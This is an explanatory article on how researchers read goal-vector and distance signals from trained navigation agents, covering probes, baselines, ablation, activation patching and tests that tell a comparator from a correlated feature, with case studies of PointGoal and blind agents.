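# Goal-vector and distance-to-goal signals inside trained navigation agents

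## Trained navigation agents and how signals are read from them

A navigation agent is a neural network that has learned to move a body, usually a simulated one, to a goal. Researchers can often predict the goal's location, direction and distance from the network's internal activity.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to find an unmarked goal in a square arena 2.5 metres across. When the agent reached the goal, the simulator moved it to a random spot, and the agent typically headed straight back. The researchers recorded the agent's memory units shortly after each relocation, and a simple regression on those recordings predicted the straight-line distance to the goal.

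The regression shows at least that the distance to the goal can be recovered from the network's activity. It can't establish that the agent measures this distance and acts to reduce it, as a thermostat acts on the gap between the set temperature and the actual one. The regression would succeed just as well if the network only kept track of where things are, or if the activity reflected how much reward the agent expected, since reward is closer when the goal is closer.

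### The parts of an agent

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a reading of its own position and heading. Many agents feed it into a recurrent network, whose activity at one step is part of its input at the next. The two common designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). With o for the observation and h for the memory state, the update is

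h(t) = f(o(t), h(t−1)).

How much an agent needs this memory depends on what it can sense. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sense only their own movement. The task, PointGoal navigation, was to reach a point given by coordinates in an unfamiliar building. The agents succeeded in 95% of episodes, but success fell to nearly zero when the researchers limited memory to the current observation.

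Two outputs usually sit on top of the memory. The policy turns the memory state into a probability for each available action. The value head produces a single number, the value estimate, which predicts the discounted reward still to come:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. In the agent of Banino and colleagues one LSTM of 256 units feeds both outputs. The value head does not choose actions. Its job is to tell the training algorithm whether an action turned out better than expected. But training adjusts the shared memory to serve both outputs, so whatever the value head needs will tend to show up there too.

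The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are trained with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other move. They see the maze as an image and move up, down, left or right. Other schemes include distance in the reward, as with the blind PointGoal agents, which also received reward for progress towards the goal. In training by imitation, the network learns to predict the next move in recorded routes. It gets no reward and normally has no value head, in which case a distance signal can't be a side effect of one.

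Agents without a recurrent memory include policies that receive the whole maze as input at once and transformers that process the full sequence of past moves. A language model can also act as the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent and goal positions decoded from a language model's activations were, on average, fewer than two squares from the true positions, even in 15 by 15 grids.

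### Goal vectors, distances and frames of reference

In this example, an agent stands in the south-west corner of a floor of square tiles, facing east, with north at the top. The goal is three tiles east and four tiles north of the agent. A wall between them, two rows north of the agent, covers the six westernmost tiles of its row, so the first gap is six columns east of the agent's column.

The goal vector is the displacement from the agent to the goal. Here it is three tiles east and four north, or equivalently a Euclidean distance of 5 tiles in a direction 53 degrees north of east. The path distance, counted in moves from tile to tile, is 13, because the agent has to go six tiles east to the gap, four north, and three back west.

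The path distance can fall while the Euclidean distance rises. As the agent moves six tiles east along its own row, the path distance drops by one with every move, from 13 to 7, while the Euclidean distance drops from 5 to 4 and then climbs back to 5. In an empty arena the two distances are equal or nearly equal, so a probe result from that setting can't settle which one a network tracks.

"Three east, four north" is an allocentric description of a displacement, because its axes are fixed to the room. For an agent facing east, the egocentric description is "three ahead, four to the left". If the agent turns to face north, the egocentric description becomes "four ahead, three to the right", while the allocentric one stays the same. If φ is the direction of the goal and θ is the agent's heading, both measured from the same fixed axis, the egocentric angle is φ − θ. The agent in *A deep reinforcement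 learning account of competition and integration* receives the distance, φ and θ as separate inputs at every step, so it has to combine the two angles itself to turn the right way. An agent whose actions are "north" or "east" doesn't need the egocentric angle.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations of an already trained agent. A linear probe's prediction is w·h + b, a weighted sum of the unit activities plus a constant. Banino and colleagues fitted linear probes using 200 episodes and a penalty on large weights, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and true values. For direction, they predicted the sine and cosine of the angle, because a regression on the angle itself would treat the nearby angles 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart. In *What do navigation agents learn about their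 environment?* (2022), Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues instead used decision trees, which also capture non-linear relations.

A successful probe shows that the quantity is decodable, but not that the agent uses or even computes it. If one memory unit holds the agent's east coordinate and another holds the goal's, a linear probe with weights of −1 and +1 will output the east component of the goal vector perfectly, though the subtraction happens only in the probe.

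There is direct evidence that agents can navigate without distance information that looks useful. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) described each goal to their agents by its exact path distances from a set of landmarks, then trained further agents on corrupted versions of that description. The most severe corruption ranked distant goals in reverse order. Under it, success in a large maze fell from about 30% to 24% with one learning algorithm and from 81% to 76% with another, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. These agents had the corrupted description from the start of training and could adapt to it, so an agent trained on accurate distances might still come to depend on them.

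Finding out what an agent depends on requires interfering with it. In ablation, researchers silence chosen units or fix them at their mean, then observe what behaviour is lost. In the PointGoal agents of Dwivedi and colleagues, fixing 50 random units out of 512 made almost no difference, while fixing just six units that carried the distance to the target caused a drastic fall in performance. The comparison with random units is essential because any damage may reduce performance. Ablation shows only that the behaviour needs those units, which may carry several kinds of information, and the loss of any of these could be responsible. A harmless ablation is also weak evidence that the agent doesn't need the information, since the same information may survive elsewhere in the network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states this limit in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

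Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. If the behaviour then follows the second run, the inserted activity carries something that the behaviour depends on. Banino and colleagues did something close to this when they swapped in the activity pattern for a different location, and the agent went there and circled a goal that did not exist. One advantage of patching over ablation is that it inserts a pattern the network really produces. It can't show which part of a large patch changed the behaviour, or what the network then computes from the inserted activity.

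In a direct activation edit, the researcher sets activations to values that need not come from any run, for instance by adding a multiple of the probe's weights w to the memory state so that the decoded goal shifts left. If the agent then veers left by a matching amount, the decoded direction causally affects behaviour. However, a large edit can push the network into states it never reaches on its own, where its behaviour may reveal little about normal operation. Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes cases in language models where an added vector changes the output although decoders fail to read the answer from the activations.

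### What a probe score has to beat

A high probe score means little without something to compare it with. Three baselines cover the most common ways of being fooled.

The easiest baseline to run is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. A random network still passes its inputs along in scrambled form, and a probe can often unscramble them. The baseline therefore tests whether a score comes from the architecture and inputs alone. Dwivedi and colleagues found that probes could read the distance and direction to the target from every PointGoal model, trained or random, as long as a sensor supplied both. In the blind agents, training made a clearer difference to a harder quantity, the floor plan of the building. The overlap between decoded and true plans averaged 32.5% for the trained agents' memory and 12.5% for an untrained memory taken along the same routes. The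 problem also occurs outside navigation. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a reward-trained network that designs molecules, and the probe score for drug-likeness on a random copy was within 0.005 of the trained network's.

The next baseline trains the same probe on the raw inputs alone, to rule out the possibility that the probe itself computes the quantity from information the network merely passed along. Sakib and colleagues found that a non-linear probe for path distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on the goal's raw coordinates, on a random projection and on a learned goal code. In a fixed maze, the goal's position determines its distance from every other location, so any code that keeps goals distinct contains all the distance information.

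There is a subtlety here. Activations are a function of the inputs, present and past, so in principle they never contain more information than the inputs do. What a network can do is make a quantity easier to read for a probe of limited power. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this into a measurement. They train one probe on the baseline input B together with the activations h, and another on B with zeros in place of h, and take

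Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The difference measures only what the activations add. For an agent with memory, a fair B would have to include past observations as well as the current one, because the position of a hidden goal may be missing from the current image but inferable from what the agent saw earlier.

The remaining baseline tests the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed language models for parts of speech. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. They call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2%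 and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Although the two were almost equally accurate on the real task, the control results showed that the more powerful probe could have memorised nearly everything.

A control for a maze would assign each tile a fixed random number and train the probe to predict the number of the tile on which the agent stands. A probe that does this as well as it predicts distance may have memorised a value for each tile. Many studies use a weaker version that shuffles the labels afresh across examples. This leaves no rule to memorise, so held-out accuracy should fall to chance for any probe. The shuffled version can detect leaks between training and test data, but it does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

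*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that high control accuracy may not be due to the probe, since the representation may make each word's identity easy to pick out. Similarly, if an agent encodes its own location precisely, a probe would easily learn the random tile numbers.

### Three explanations of a readable distance

If a distance signal beats all three baselines, training has made the distance more accessible than it was in the inputs, and the probe isn't memorising. There are three main candidates for what the signal does in each agent.

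A goal vector decoded by a probe could be the output of a comparator. A comparator is a part of the network that subtracts the agent's current position from a reference signal (the goal's position) and passes on the difference as an error signal, which drives action that reduces the error. Showing that the network works this way requires intervening on the goal position, the current position and the difference, which a probe does not do.

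The decoded distance signal could instead be a correlated feature of the network's world model, its internal record of its surroundings. If that record includes the agent and the goal, a probe could decode the distance between them even if the policy doesn't use it. The blind PointGoal agents spend most of an episode following walls, and each step along a wall may not depend on the remaining distance.

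The signal could also be a trace of the value estimate. In the maze with +1 at the goal and −0.1 for every other move, an agent that is d moves away and takes the shortest route will collect 1.1 − 0.1d, ignoring discounting. That is 0.6 from five moves away and 0.1 from ten. An accurate value estimate in that maze is therefore a linear function of path distance, and a probe would find that distance even if the policy didn't use it. This explanation could also apply to the agent in the arena, because its value head and policy share one memory. Banino and colleagues mapped that agent's value estimate across a larger maze with several rooms and found that it approximated the Euclidean distance to the goal.

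## What a comparator is and how to tell one from a correlated feature

### Reference, error and loop

In a thermostat, the dial sets the reference signal, say 20 degrees, and a sensor measures the current value, say 17 degrees. The comparator outputs the difference, an error signal of 3 degrees, which turns up the heating. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the heating goes down. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the output changes the same quantity that the sensor measures. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the error grows and the heating comes back up, although the thermostat has no information about the window.

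In the simplest version, proportional control, the corrective action u is a fixed multiple K of the error:

e = r − x, u = K·e,

where r is the reference and x the current value. The same two equations work for quantities other than temperature. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) applies them to a neural network, with r as the target activity of the final layer. In reinforcement learning, *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) treats an agent's "desired goal" as the reference and its "achieved goal", the one it has reached in its present state, as the current value.

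Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this loop to define purpose. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour that depends, while it is going on, on the difference between the present state and the final one. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour qualifies. A snake's strike at a frog does not, however well aimed, because it is over before visual feedback could correct it. An agent replaying a memorised route does not qualify either, because no error signal guides its movement. They deliberately left the object's internal organisation out of the definition, so an agent could meet it without anyone having found a comparator inside.

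The control theorist William Powers described the internal parts in a 1973 article, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989). A control system has to sense a quantity, compare the sensor signal with a reference signal, and pass the error to outputs that affect the sensed quantity. To find out what a system controls, Powers proposed that the experimenter guess the quantity, disturb it, and compare the change with the one expected from physics if nothing resists. For example, a sideways force of one kilogram should lift a soldier's relaxed arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves by only one degree, the soldier is controlling its position. Like the 1943 definition, this procedure works from outside the system, so it identifies the controlled quantity but not where the system subtracts one signal from the other.

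### A worked displacement

An agent stands at (2, 1) on an open floor, facing north, and the goal is at (5, 5). The first coordinate runs east and the second north. With the goal position g as the reference and the agent's position p as the current value, the error is the goal vector:

e = g − p = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4).

The error vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and direction arctan(3/4), about 37 degrees east of north, so the agent, facing north, has to turn 37 degrees to the right. Moving one unit in that direction takes it to (2.6, 1.8), where the error is (2.4, 3.2) and the distance is 4. At the goal the error is (0, 0).

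Now suppose something pushes the agent two units east when it is at (2.6, 1.8). The error becomes (0.4, 3.2), which points 7 degrees east of north. An agent that acts on the error turns about 30 degrees left and still reaches the goal, but one that replays its planned route continues in the old direction and ends up at (7, 5), two units east of the goal.

### Four tests

The formula e = g − p gives four tests for a candidate signal inside a network. Here p is the position encoded in the network's activity, which may differ from the agent's true position. Researchers need to edit this encoded position directly, because moving the agent's body also changes the camera image and much else.

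A comparator's signal must change when either the goal's position g or the agent's position p changes alone. This excludes a signal that records only the goal, which stays the same as the agent walks, and one that records only the agent's place. If the goal never moves during the experiment, each place has one fixed distance to it, so a probe can learn distance from a code for place alone. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study reaching movements. Bremner (2012) varied the positions of hand, gaze and target independently while recording from part of the parietal cortex, and found that neurons there mostly encoded the target's position relative to the hand. If the hand had stayed in one position, that code would have looked the same as a code for the target's place in the room.

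*Zero at the goal.* The error is (0, 0) at every goal, so the signal should be in the same state when the agent stands on a goal at (5, 5) as when it stands on one at (9, 2). Separate records of the agent's and the goal's positions fail this test, because both differ between the two cases. A value estimate typically approaches its highest level near the goal, not zero. Researchers have to check this on the network's activity or its effect on action, not on a probe's output, because a probe can turn any constant level into zero by adding a constant.

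*Equivalent shifts.* Moving the believed position by +δ must change the signal exactly as moving the goal by −δ does:

g − (p + δ) = (g − δ) − p.

With δ = (1, 0), one edit changes the agent's estimated position to (3, 1), and the other changes its goal to (4, 5). Both give an error of (2, 4) and a right turn of about 27 degrees. Separate records of position and goal fail this test too, because the two edits change different units. The probe's output is also useless here, because a probe that subtracts one record from the other passes perfectly. If the agent's actions pass but the activity at the chosen site doesn't, the subtraction may happen further downstream. A value estimate in an open room can pass this test, since it may depend only on the distance between agent and goal.

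A comparator's error signal must drive the agent to reduce the error towards zero. Editing the signal while leaving both position records unchanged must therefore change the action in the predicted way. If a researcher replaces (3, 4) with (−3, 4), the agent should turn 37 degrees left. If the researcher keeps adding (1, 0) to the error, the agent should settle one unit east of the goal, where the edited error is zero. An edit that merely disrupts the agent's movement doesn't pass the test. This test excludes world-model features that the policy ignores and value estimates used only for training.

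### Agents that pass some of the tests

Many PointGoal agents have a sensor that reports the distance and direction to the goal at every step. Activity that relays this reading depends on the positions of both agent and goal, reaches zero at the goal and can drive the turn. But the simulator has already subtracted one position from the other, so the network needs no record of either and may contain nothing to run the shift test on. Agent and simulator together form a complete control loop, in which the simulator makes the comparison and the network receives the result. The six distance units that mattered so much to the agents of Dwivedi and colleagues may only relay that result.

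A lookup table is harder to tell from a comparator. A network that has memorised one action for each place will recover from any push while the goal stays fixed, so from outside it seems to control its distance to the goal. If the goal moves, however, the agent keeps walking to the old spot. A larger table, with an action for every pair of place and goal, avoids this failure. On a 5 by 5 floor it needs 25 × 24 = 600 entries, and every one can match the action of an agent that subtracts its position from the goal's.

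An agent that subtracts and one that uses a lookup table should perform differently on pairs left out of training. The route from (1, 1) to (4, 5) and the route from (2, 1) to (5, 5) have the same goal vector, so an agent that subtracts can treat them alike. If one of these pairs is missing from the table, there is no reason to expect a correct answer for it. Powers made a similar objection to psychologists who explained an animal's compensating movements as learned responses to cues, since such responses could not account for success in a novel situation. But neural networks often interpolate between the cases they have learned, so good performance on new pairs is weaker evidence of subtraction than a shift test on the internal activity.

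An agent can also navigate by estimating the value of each neighbouring tile and stepping onto the one with the highest value. These estimates drive actions that bring the agent closer to the goal, but the agent only compares neighbouring tiles with one another. It never subtracts its own position from the goal's, and it needs no reference signal. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the agent's choices unchanged because the tiles keep their ranking, whereas adding a constant to a comparator's error moves the point where the agent stops.

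### When a wall blocks the straight line

The most serious objection to navigating by subtraction is that it ignores walls. On the walled floor described earlier, the goal lies three tiles east and four north of the agent. An agent that only tries to shrink the goal vector goes three tiles east and one north, and meets the wall. The remaining error is (0, 3), which points straight into the wall. The open route from there takes nine moves, but it starts with a move east that increases the straight-line distance to the goal, so the agent gets stuck.

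Straight-line distance causes the same trouble when used as a training reward. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) describes how such a reward creates a local optimum, a spot where the agent stays because moving away lowers its reward. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) proposed counting the actions needed to reach the goal instead. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compared two kinds of simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze, one using Euclidean distances and the other using distances in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry well suited to branching structures. In a representative run, the Euclidean agent ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal region and fell. The hyperbolic agent walked round the corner and stood at the goal. This is evidence of a straight-line bias in behaviour, but it doesn't locate a subtraction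 in either network.

A comparator can still work in a maze if something else sets its reference. Powers describes a soldier pointing at a moving helicopter. One control system holds the arm in position, and a higher one keeps the arm on target by changing the position the lower system holds. A maze agent could likewise set its reference to a gap in the wall, then switch to the goal once it is through. Subtracting the agent's position from the reference would then give usable moves on each leg. Researchers would have to run the four tests with the current waypoint in place of the goal. A decoded vector to the final goal might appear unused even while a comparator was steering the agent.

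An agent could also obtain the correct distance without subtracting coordinates at all. Sakib and colleagues computed their landmark distances by breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a landmark one tile at a time. They then recovered the distance between a state s and a goal g by what they call min-plus decoding: add the distances through each landmark a, and take the smallest sum,

d(s, g) ≈ min over a of [d(s, a) + d(a, g)].

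With a landmark in the gap of the example wall, the sum is 8 + 5 = 13, which is the true path distance. The result is exact whenever some landmark lies on a shortest route. So if a probe finds path distance in a maze where it differs clearly from straight-line distance, the signal can't come from subtracting coordinates alone.

### Steering without distance

Steering needs only the direction of the goal vector. The vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) all give the same turn of 37 degrees. Distance matters for deciding when to stop and how fast to go. Under proportional control with a gain of K = 0.2, an agent would move at 1 unit per step when the goal is 5 units away, and at 0.2 units per step when it is 1 unit away.

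An agent with a fixed stride can't slow down as it nears the goal, so it doesn't need to know the distance for braking. If the simulator also ends the episode or relocates the agent as soon as it touches the goal, the agent never has to decide when to stop. It may then leave the distance signal unused, even though a real comparator supplies the direction at every step. An unchanged route after the distance signal is removed therefore doesn't rule out a comparator. Researchers would also need to edit the direction signal separately and test whether distance affects braking and stopping.

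Recordings from people suggest a modest link between distance and braking. In *Neurons in human motor thalamus encode reach kinematics and positional errors related to braking*, 79 of 138 recorded units significantly encoded a combination of fingertip movement and remaining error. For the 59 units that movement alone already fitted, adding the error explained only an additional 0.026 of the variance on average.

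### From a decodable goal vector to a comparator

The inference from a successful probe to a comparator is tempting because each step looks small:

1. A probe predicts the goal vector from the network's activations.
2. The activations therefore contain the goal vector in a form that later layers can read.
3. Later layers do read it, and the policy acts on it.
4. A goal vector that the policy acts on must come from a subtraction inside the network.
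5. The network therefore contains a comparator.

Neuroscientists have long inferred from successful decoding that information is in a form the brain can read. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls a closely related inference the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false, because linear decoders exploit any difference that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one brain-imaging study the paper discusses, a decoder identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region specialised for motion.

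Their objection is weaker for artificial networks in one respect. A brain scan blurs many neurons together, but a probe can receive exactly the numbers the next layer does. If a linear probe works, the next layer could in principle compute the same weighted sum, though the network may never do so. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, which worked because the two are systematically related. Separate records of the agent's and goal's positions are related to the goal vector just as systematically.

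The weakest step is the claim that later layers use the information they could read. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) raises the general objection that a probe can decode information the network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example in a vision network trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activity of those patches did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activity could flip the answer. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much a site affects the output.

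Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the answer in a language model that judged statements true or false. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these by their alignment with a truth probe and by their influence on the answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In the case closest to navigation, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* patched single layers with activity from a run with a different agent or goal position, and the action changed in none of 456 runs.

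Even if the policy acts on the goal vector, the network may not compute it by subtracting the agent's position from the goal's. A sensor may have supplied the vector, or the network may have memorised it for each pair of positions.

### Why a decodable vector is still evidence

Finding a decodable goal vector in an agent makes an internal comparator more likely but doesn't prove there is one. Agents with a comparator should usually have such a vector, but agents without one can have it too, and the more often they do, the weaker the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a comparator is 30% and that a probe would succeed in 95% of agents with one. If it would also succeed in 60% of agents without one, success raises the probability only to about 40%. If an experiment has ruled out sensors, raw inputs and fixed goals as explanations, so that the probe would succeed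 in only 20% of agents without a comparator, success raises the probability to about 67%.

There is also evidence that correlated features are good places to look. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the top 200 features for the probe and the top 200 for the model's answer had 22 in common, a small share but more than the two to three expected by chance. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that, in one model, a probe reached perfect accuracy at the layer where intervention had the largest effect. The property could also be decoded from a wide range of other early layers, so the probe narrowed the search without identifying the site. In a second model, a probe picked out particular layers, but intervening along the probed direction had no effect.

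The most encouraging result comes from a navigation policy with a recurrent memory, where correlation was a good guide to what the behaviour depended on. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gave agents a memory state that the network had settled into after solving the task, which cut the typical time to convergence to about 50 steps. Randomising the memory dimensions with the highest correlations in an earlier analysis returned the typical time to about 250 steps, while the uncorrelated dimensions were irrelevant. The experiment doesn't show that the correlated dimensions held a goal vector.

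Probe results are even stronger evidence when the probe's errors match the agent's. Ritchie and colleagues recommend linking the structure of brain activity to behaviour through an explicit model, and cite studies in which a stimulus's distance from a decoder's decision boundary predicted how quickly people responded. Similarly, when the direction decoded from a navigation agent is 10 degrees too far left, the agent should veer about 10 degrees left on the same step. If the policy ignores the signal, the signal's errors have no direct reason to match the agent's. They might still match if an error in the agent's position estimate distorted both the signal and the action, so the drive test is still necessary.

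## Goal vectors supplied by a sensor and goal vectors computed inside the agent

### PointGoal navigation and the "GPS+Compass" sensor

In PointGoal navigation, the agent starts at a random spot and receives the goal's coordinates relative to that spot. It can usually move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. An episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop close to the goal. The threshold is 20 centimetres for the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues and 36 centimetres in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022). The agent therefore needs some signal of distance, at least near the goal.

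Researchers score path efficiency as well as success. The usual measure, SPL (success weighted by path length), is an average over N episodes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ).

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 50%.

Most of these agents have a "GPS+Compass" sensor, which gives their exact position and heading relative to their starting point at every step. They therefore don't need to track their position by adding up their own movements (path integration), as an animal would have to do in the dark.

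Papers on PointGoal navigation differ in how much they process the sensor's reading before the policy receives it, and so in how much the policy must compute itself. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) describes a standard policy that receives the goal coordinates and the agent's location as separate inputs. In the system of Partsey and colleagues, software outside the policy computes the goal's current position relative to the agent and passes the result to the policy. Decoding this relative position from the first policy would suggest that the policy had computed it, while decoding it from the second could simply recover the input.

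### What each kind of input leaves to the network

Suppose the goal is 6 metres ahead of the starting point and 4 metres to its left, so g = (6, 4). The agent has moved to p = (2, 1) and now faces 90 degrees to the left of its starting direction, so θ = 90°.

If a sensor supplies the current goal vector at every step, the network receives an input such as "5 metres away, 53 degrees to the right" and doesn't have to subtract positions or rotate coordinates to get it.

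If the network receives g, p and θ separately, it first has to subtract, Δ = g − p = (4, 3), and then rotate the result into its own frame:

ahead = cos θ · Δx + sin θ · Δy = 3

left = −sin θ · Δx + cos θ · Δy = −4.

The goal is 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right. A neural network can subtract the agent's position from the goal's with a single weighted sum. The rotation is harder because it multiplies the displacement by the sine and cosine of the heading, which no weighted sum of the inputs can do. A linear probe can therefore do the subtraction itself, but it can't compute the egocentric vector from the raw inputs.

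If the network receives the goal only once, at the start, it has to keep the goal vector up to date as it moves. With v for the egocentric goal vector, m for the agent's movement during a step and Δθ for its turn to the left, the update is

v(t+1) = R(−Δθ) · (v(t) − m),

where R(−Δθ) rotates a vector by the opposite of the agent's turn. In the example, moving forward 25 centimetres leaves the goal 2.75 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right. Turning 30 degrees to the right then puts it 4.38 metres ahead and 2.09 metres to the right. Without a position sensor, the network also has to estimate m and Δθ, typically by comparing successive camera images.

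This update subtracts each movement from the remaining displacement, so the network needs no record of its position. The network could instead add up its movements to estimate its position and subtract that estimate from a remembered goal. Both methods give the same vector, so a probe trained on that vector could not distinguish them. An intervention might distinguish them, because only the second method keeps a position estimate that can be edited.

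### A supplied vector in the iSEE agents

Dwivedi and colleagues studied agents that receive the distance and direction to the target from a sensor at every step. They used their analysis system, iSEE, to look for interpretable information in the units of the agent's recurrent memory, a GRU. The PointGoal agent reached the target in 92.5% of episodes with a ResNet, a deep image-processing network, and in 87.8% with a simpler convolutional network.

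The researchers recorded the GRU's activity along trajectories made by people. This gave the trained and untrained networks the same routes, which an untrained agent would never have found by itself. They trained gradient-boosted trees to predict quantities such as the distance to the target from this activity. Gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The researchers could then rank the GRU units by how much they contributed to each prediction.

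As reported earlier, probes could decode target distance and direction even from untrained networks. When the researchers replaced the sensor's output with noise, the probes could no longer decode either one. This supports the earlier suggestion that the GRU only relays the sensor's reading.

The ablations, which used the agent with the simpler image network, show how easily one can misidentify what a group of units does. The researchers silenced the 50 units most relevant to the agent's distance from its starting point, which badly damaged performance. Those 50 included the six target-distance units described earlier, whose loss is damaging by itself, so the result is weak evidence that the agent navigates by its distance from the start.

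This is good evidence that the policy uses the supplied distance, but it doesn't show what for. Losing the distance signal could have ruined the agent's decision about when to stop without affecting its steering, which needs only direction. Replacing the distance with a false value would be more informative. If the agent stopped two metres short when its internal distance was two metres too low, the signal would clearly control stopping.

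The study also includes an object-goal agent, which has to find a given type of object and receives no coordinates. Silencing ten units that carried information about its target sharply reduced path efficiency. The network must have extracted that information from camera images, so this signal, unlike the PointGoal distance, is computed inside the agent. It need not come from subtracting the agent's position from the object's, because the object's size in the image indicates how far away it is even if the network records neither position.

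### Blind agents with separate coordinates

The agents of Wijmans and colleagues are a better place to look for an internal subtraction. According to the main text, they observe the goal's coordinates, their own coordinates and their heading, all relative to the start. The network never receives the direction to the goal, so it has to compute that direction itself.

The appendix adds another input, however:

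min(‖g − p‖, 0.5).

This input is the straight-line distance to the goal, capped at half a metre. Within half a metre it gives the exact distance, computed by the simulator, and farther away it stays at 0.5 whatever the distance. Wijmans and colleagues added it because the agents did not learn to stop reliably without it. The simulator therefore supplied part of a comparator's output near the goal, where the agents most needed it. Their need for this help is mild evidence against a precise distance comparator inside the network, but the task may have demanded too much precision, since routes could be up to 30 metres long and the agent had to stop within 20 centimetres.

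Separate layers turn the goal, the agent's position, its heading and the closeness signal into 32 numbers each. These enter a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer, along with 32 numbers for the previous action. The goal and the agent's position are first combined at the LSTM's input, so any learned subtraction must happen there or later.

The agents' 95.1% success rate in unfamiliar buildings makes it likely that they combine the two positions. Each episode has a new coordinate system, which depends on where the agent starts, so a memorised list of places and actions would not help. Wijmans and colleagues also trained the same architecture in a single building with fixed coordinates. That agent took almost the shortest possible paths (an SPL of about 99%) but never succeeded in new buildings. It seems to have learned something close to the lookup table described earlier. It may still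 have subtracted one position from the other, because an agent that had not learned to follow walls could steer towards the goal and get stuck. But the comparison shows that giving a network separate coordinates does not force it to learn a general way of combining them.

Wijmans and colleagues tested an explicit comparator, a hand-written "Bug" algorithm that faces the goal, walks towards it, and follows any wall it meets. They also told it whether to go left or right at each wall, which gave it an unfair advantage. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was 46%, compared with 62.9% for the trained agent. A goal vector combined with wall-following is therefore enough to reach the goal in these buildings, but the trained agent finds more efficient routes.

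### What the blind agents remember

A blind agent's current observation contains the goal and the agent's position and heading, so it can compute the goal vector by subtraction and rotation without memory. The blind agents' near-total failure without memory, described earlier, is therefore not evidence about the goal vector. The current observation doesn't include where the agent has already run into walls, so the agent needs memory for that. Performance kept improving as the researchers extended the memory to about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

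The agents have no collision sensor, but a linear classifier identified collisions from their memory state with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy using only ten of the state's 3,072 values. An agent can infer a collision when a forward action produces less movement than usual. It may be comparing expected and actual movement internally, although this comparison does not measure its distance to the goal.

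To find out what else the memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent travel from a start S to a target T, then copied its final memory state into a second agent that made the same journey. They had trained this second agent, which had the same architecture, to start from such memories. Its SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

The memory accounts for only part of the 22-point difference. In control runs, the second agent started with an empty memory or with one produced by an untrained network moved along the same route. With the real memory, the agent scored 13 points higher on SPL and 4 points higher on success than in either control. The rest of the gap must have other causes. One is that the researchers left out the roughly 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed.

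The transplant worked equally well for the return journey from T to S. A stored vector to the original goal would point to the wrong place on that journey, so the benefit more likely came from a memory of the layout. The routes support this, because the second agent cut out loops the first had made and sometimes crossed areas the first had never visited.

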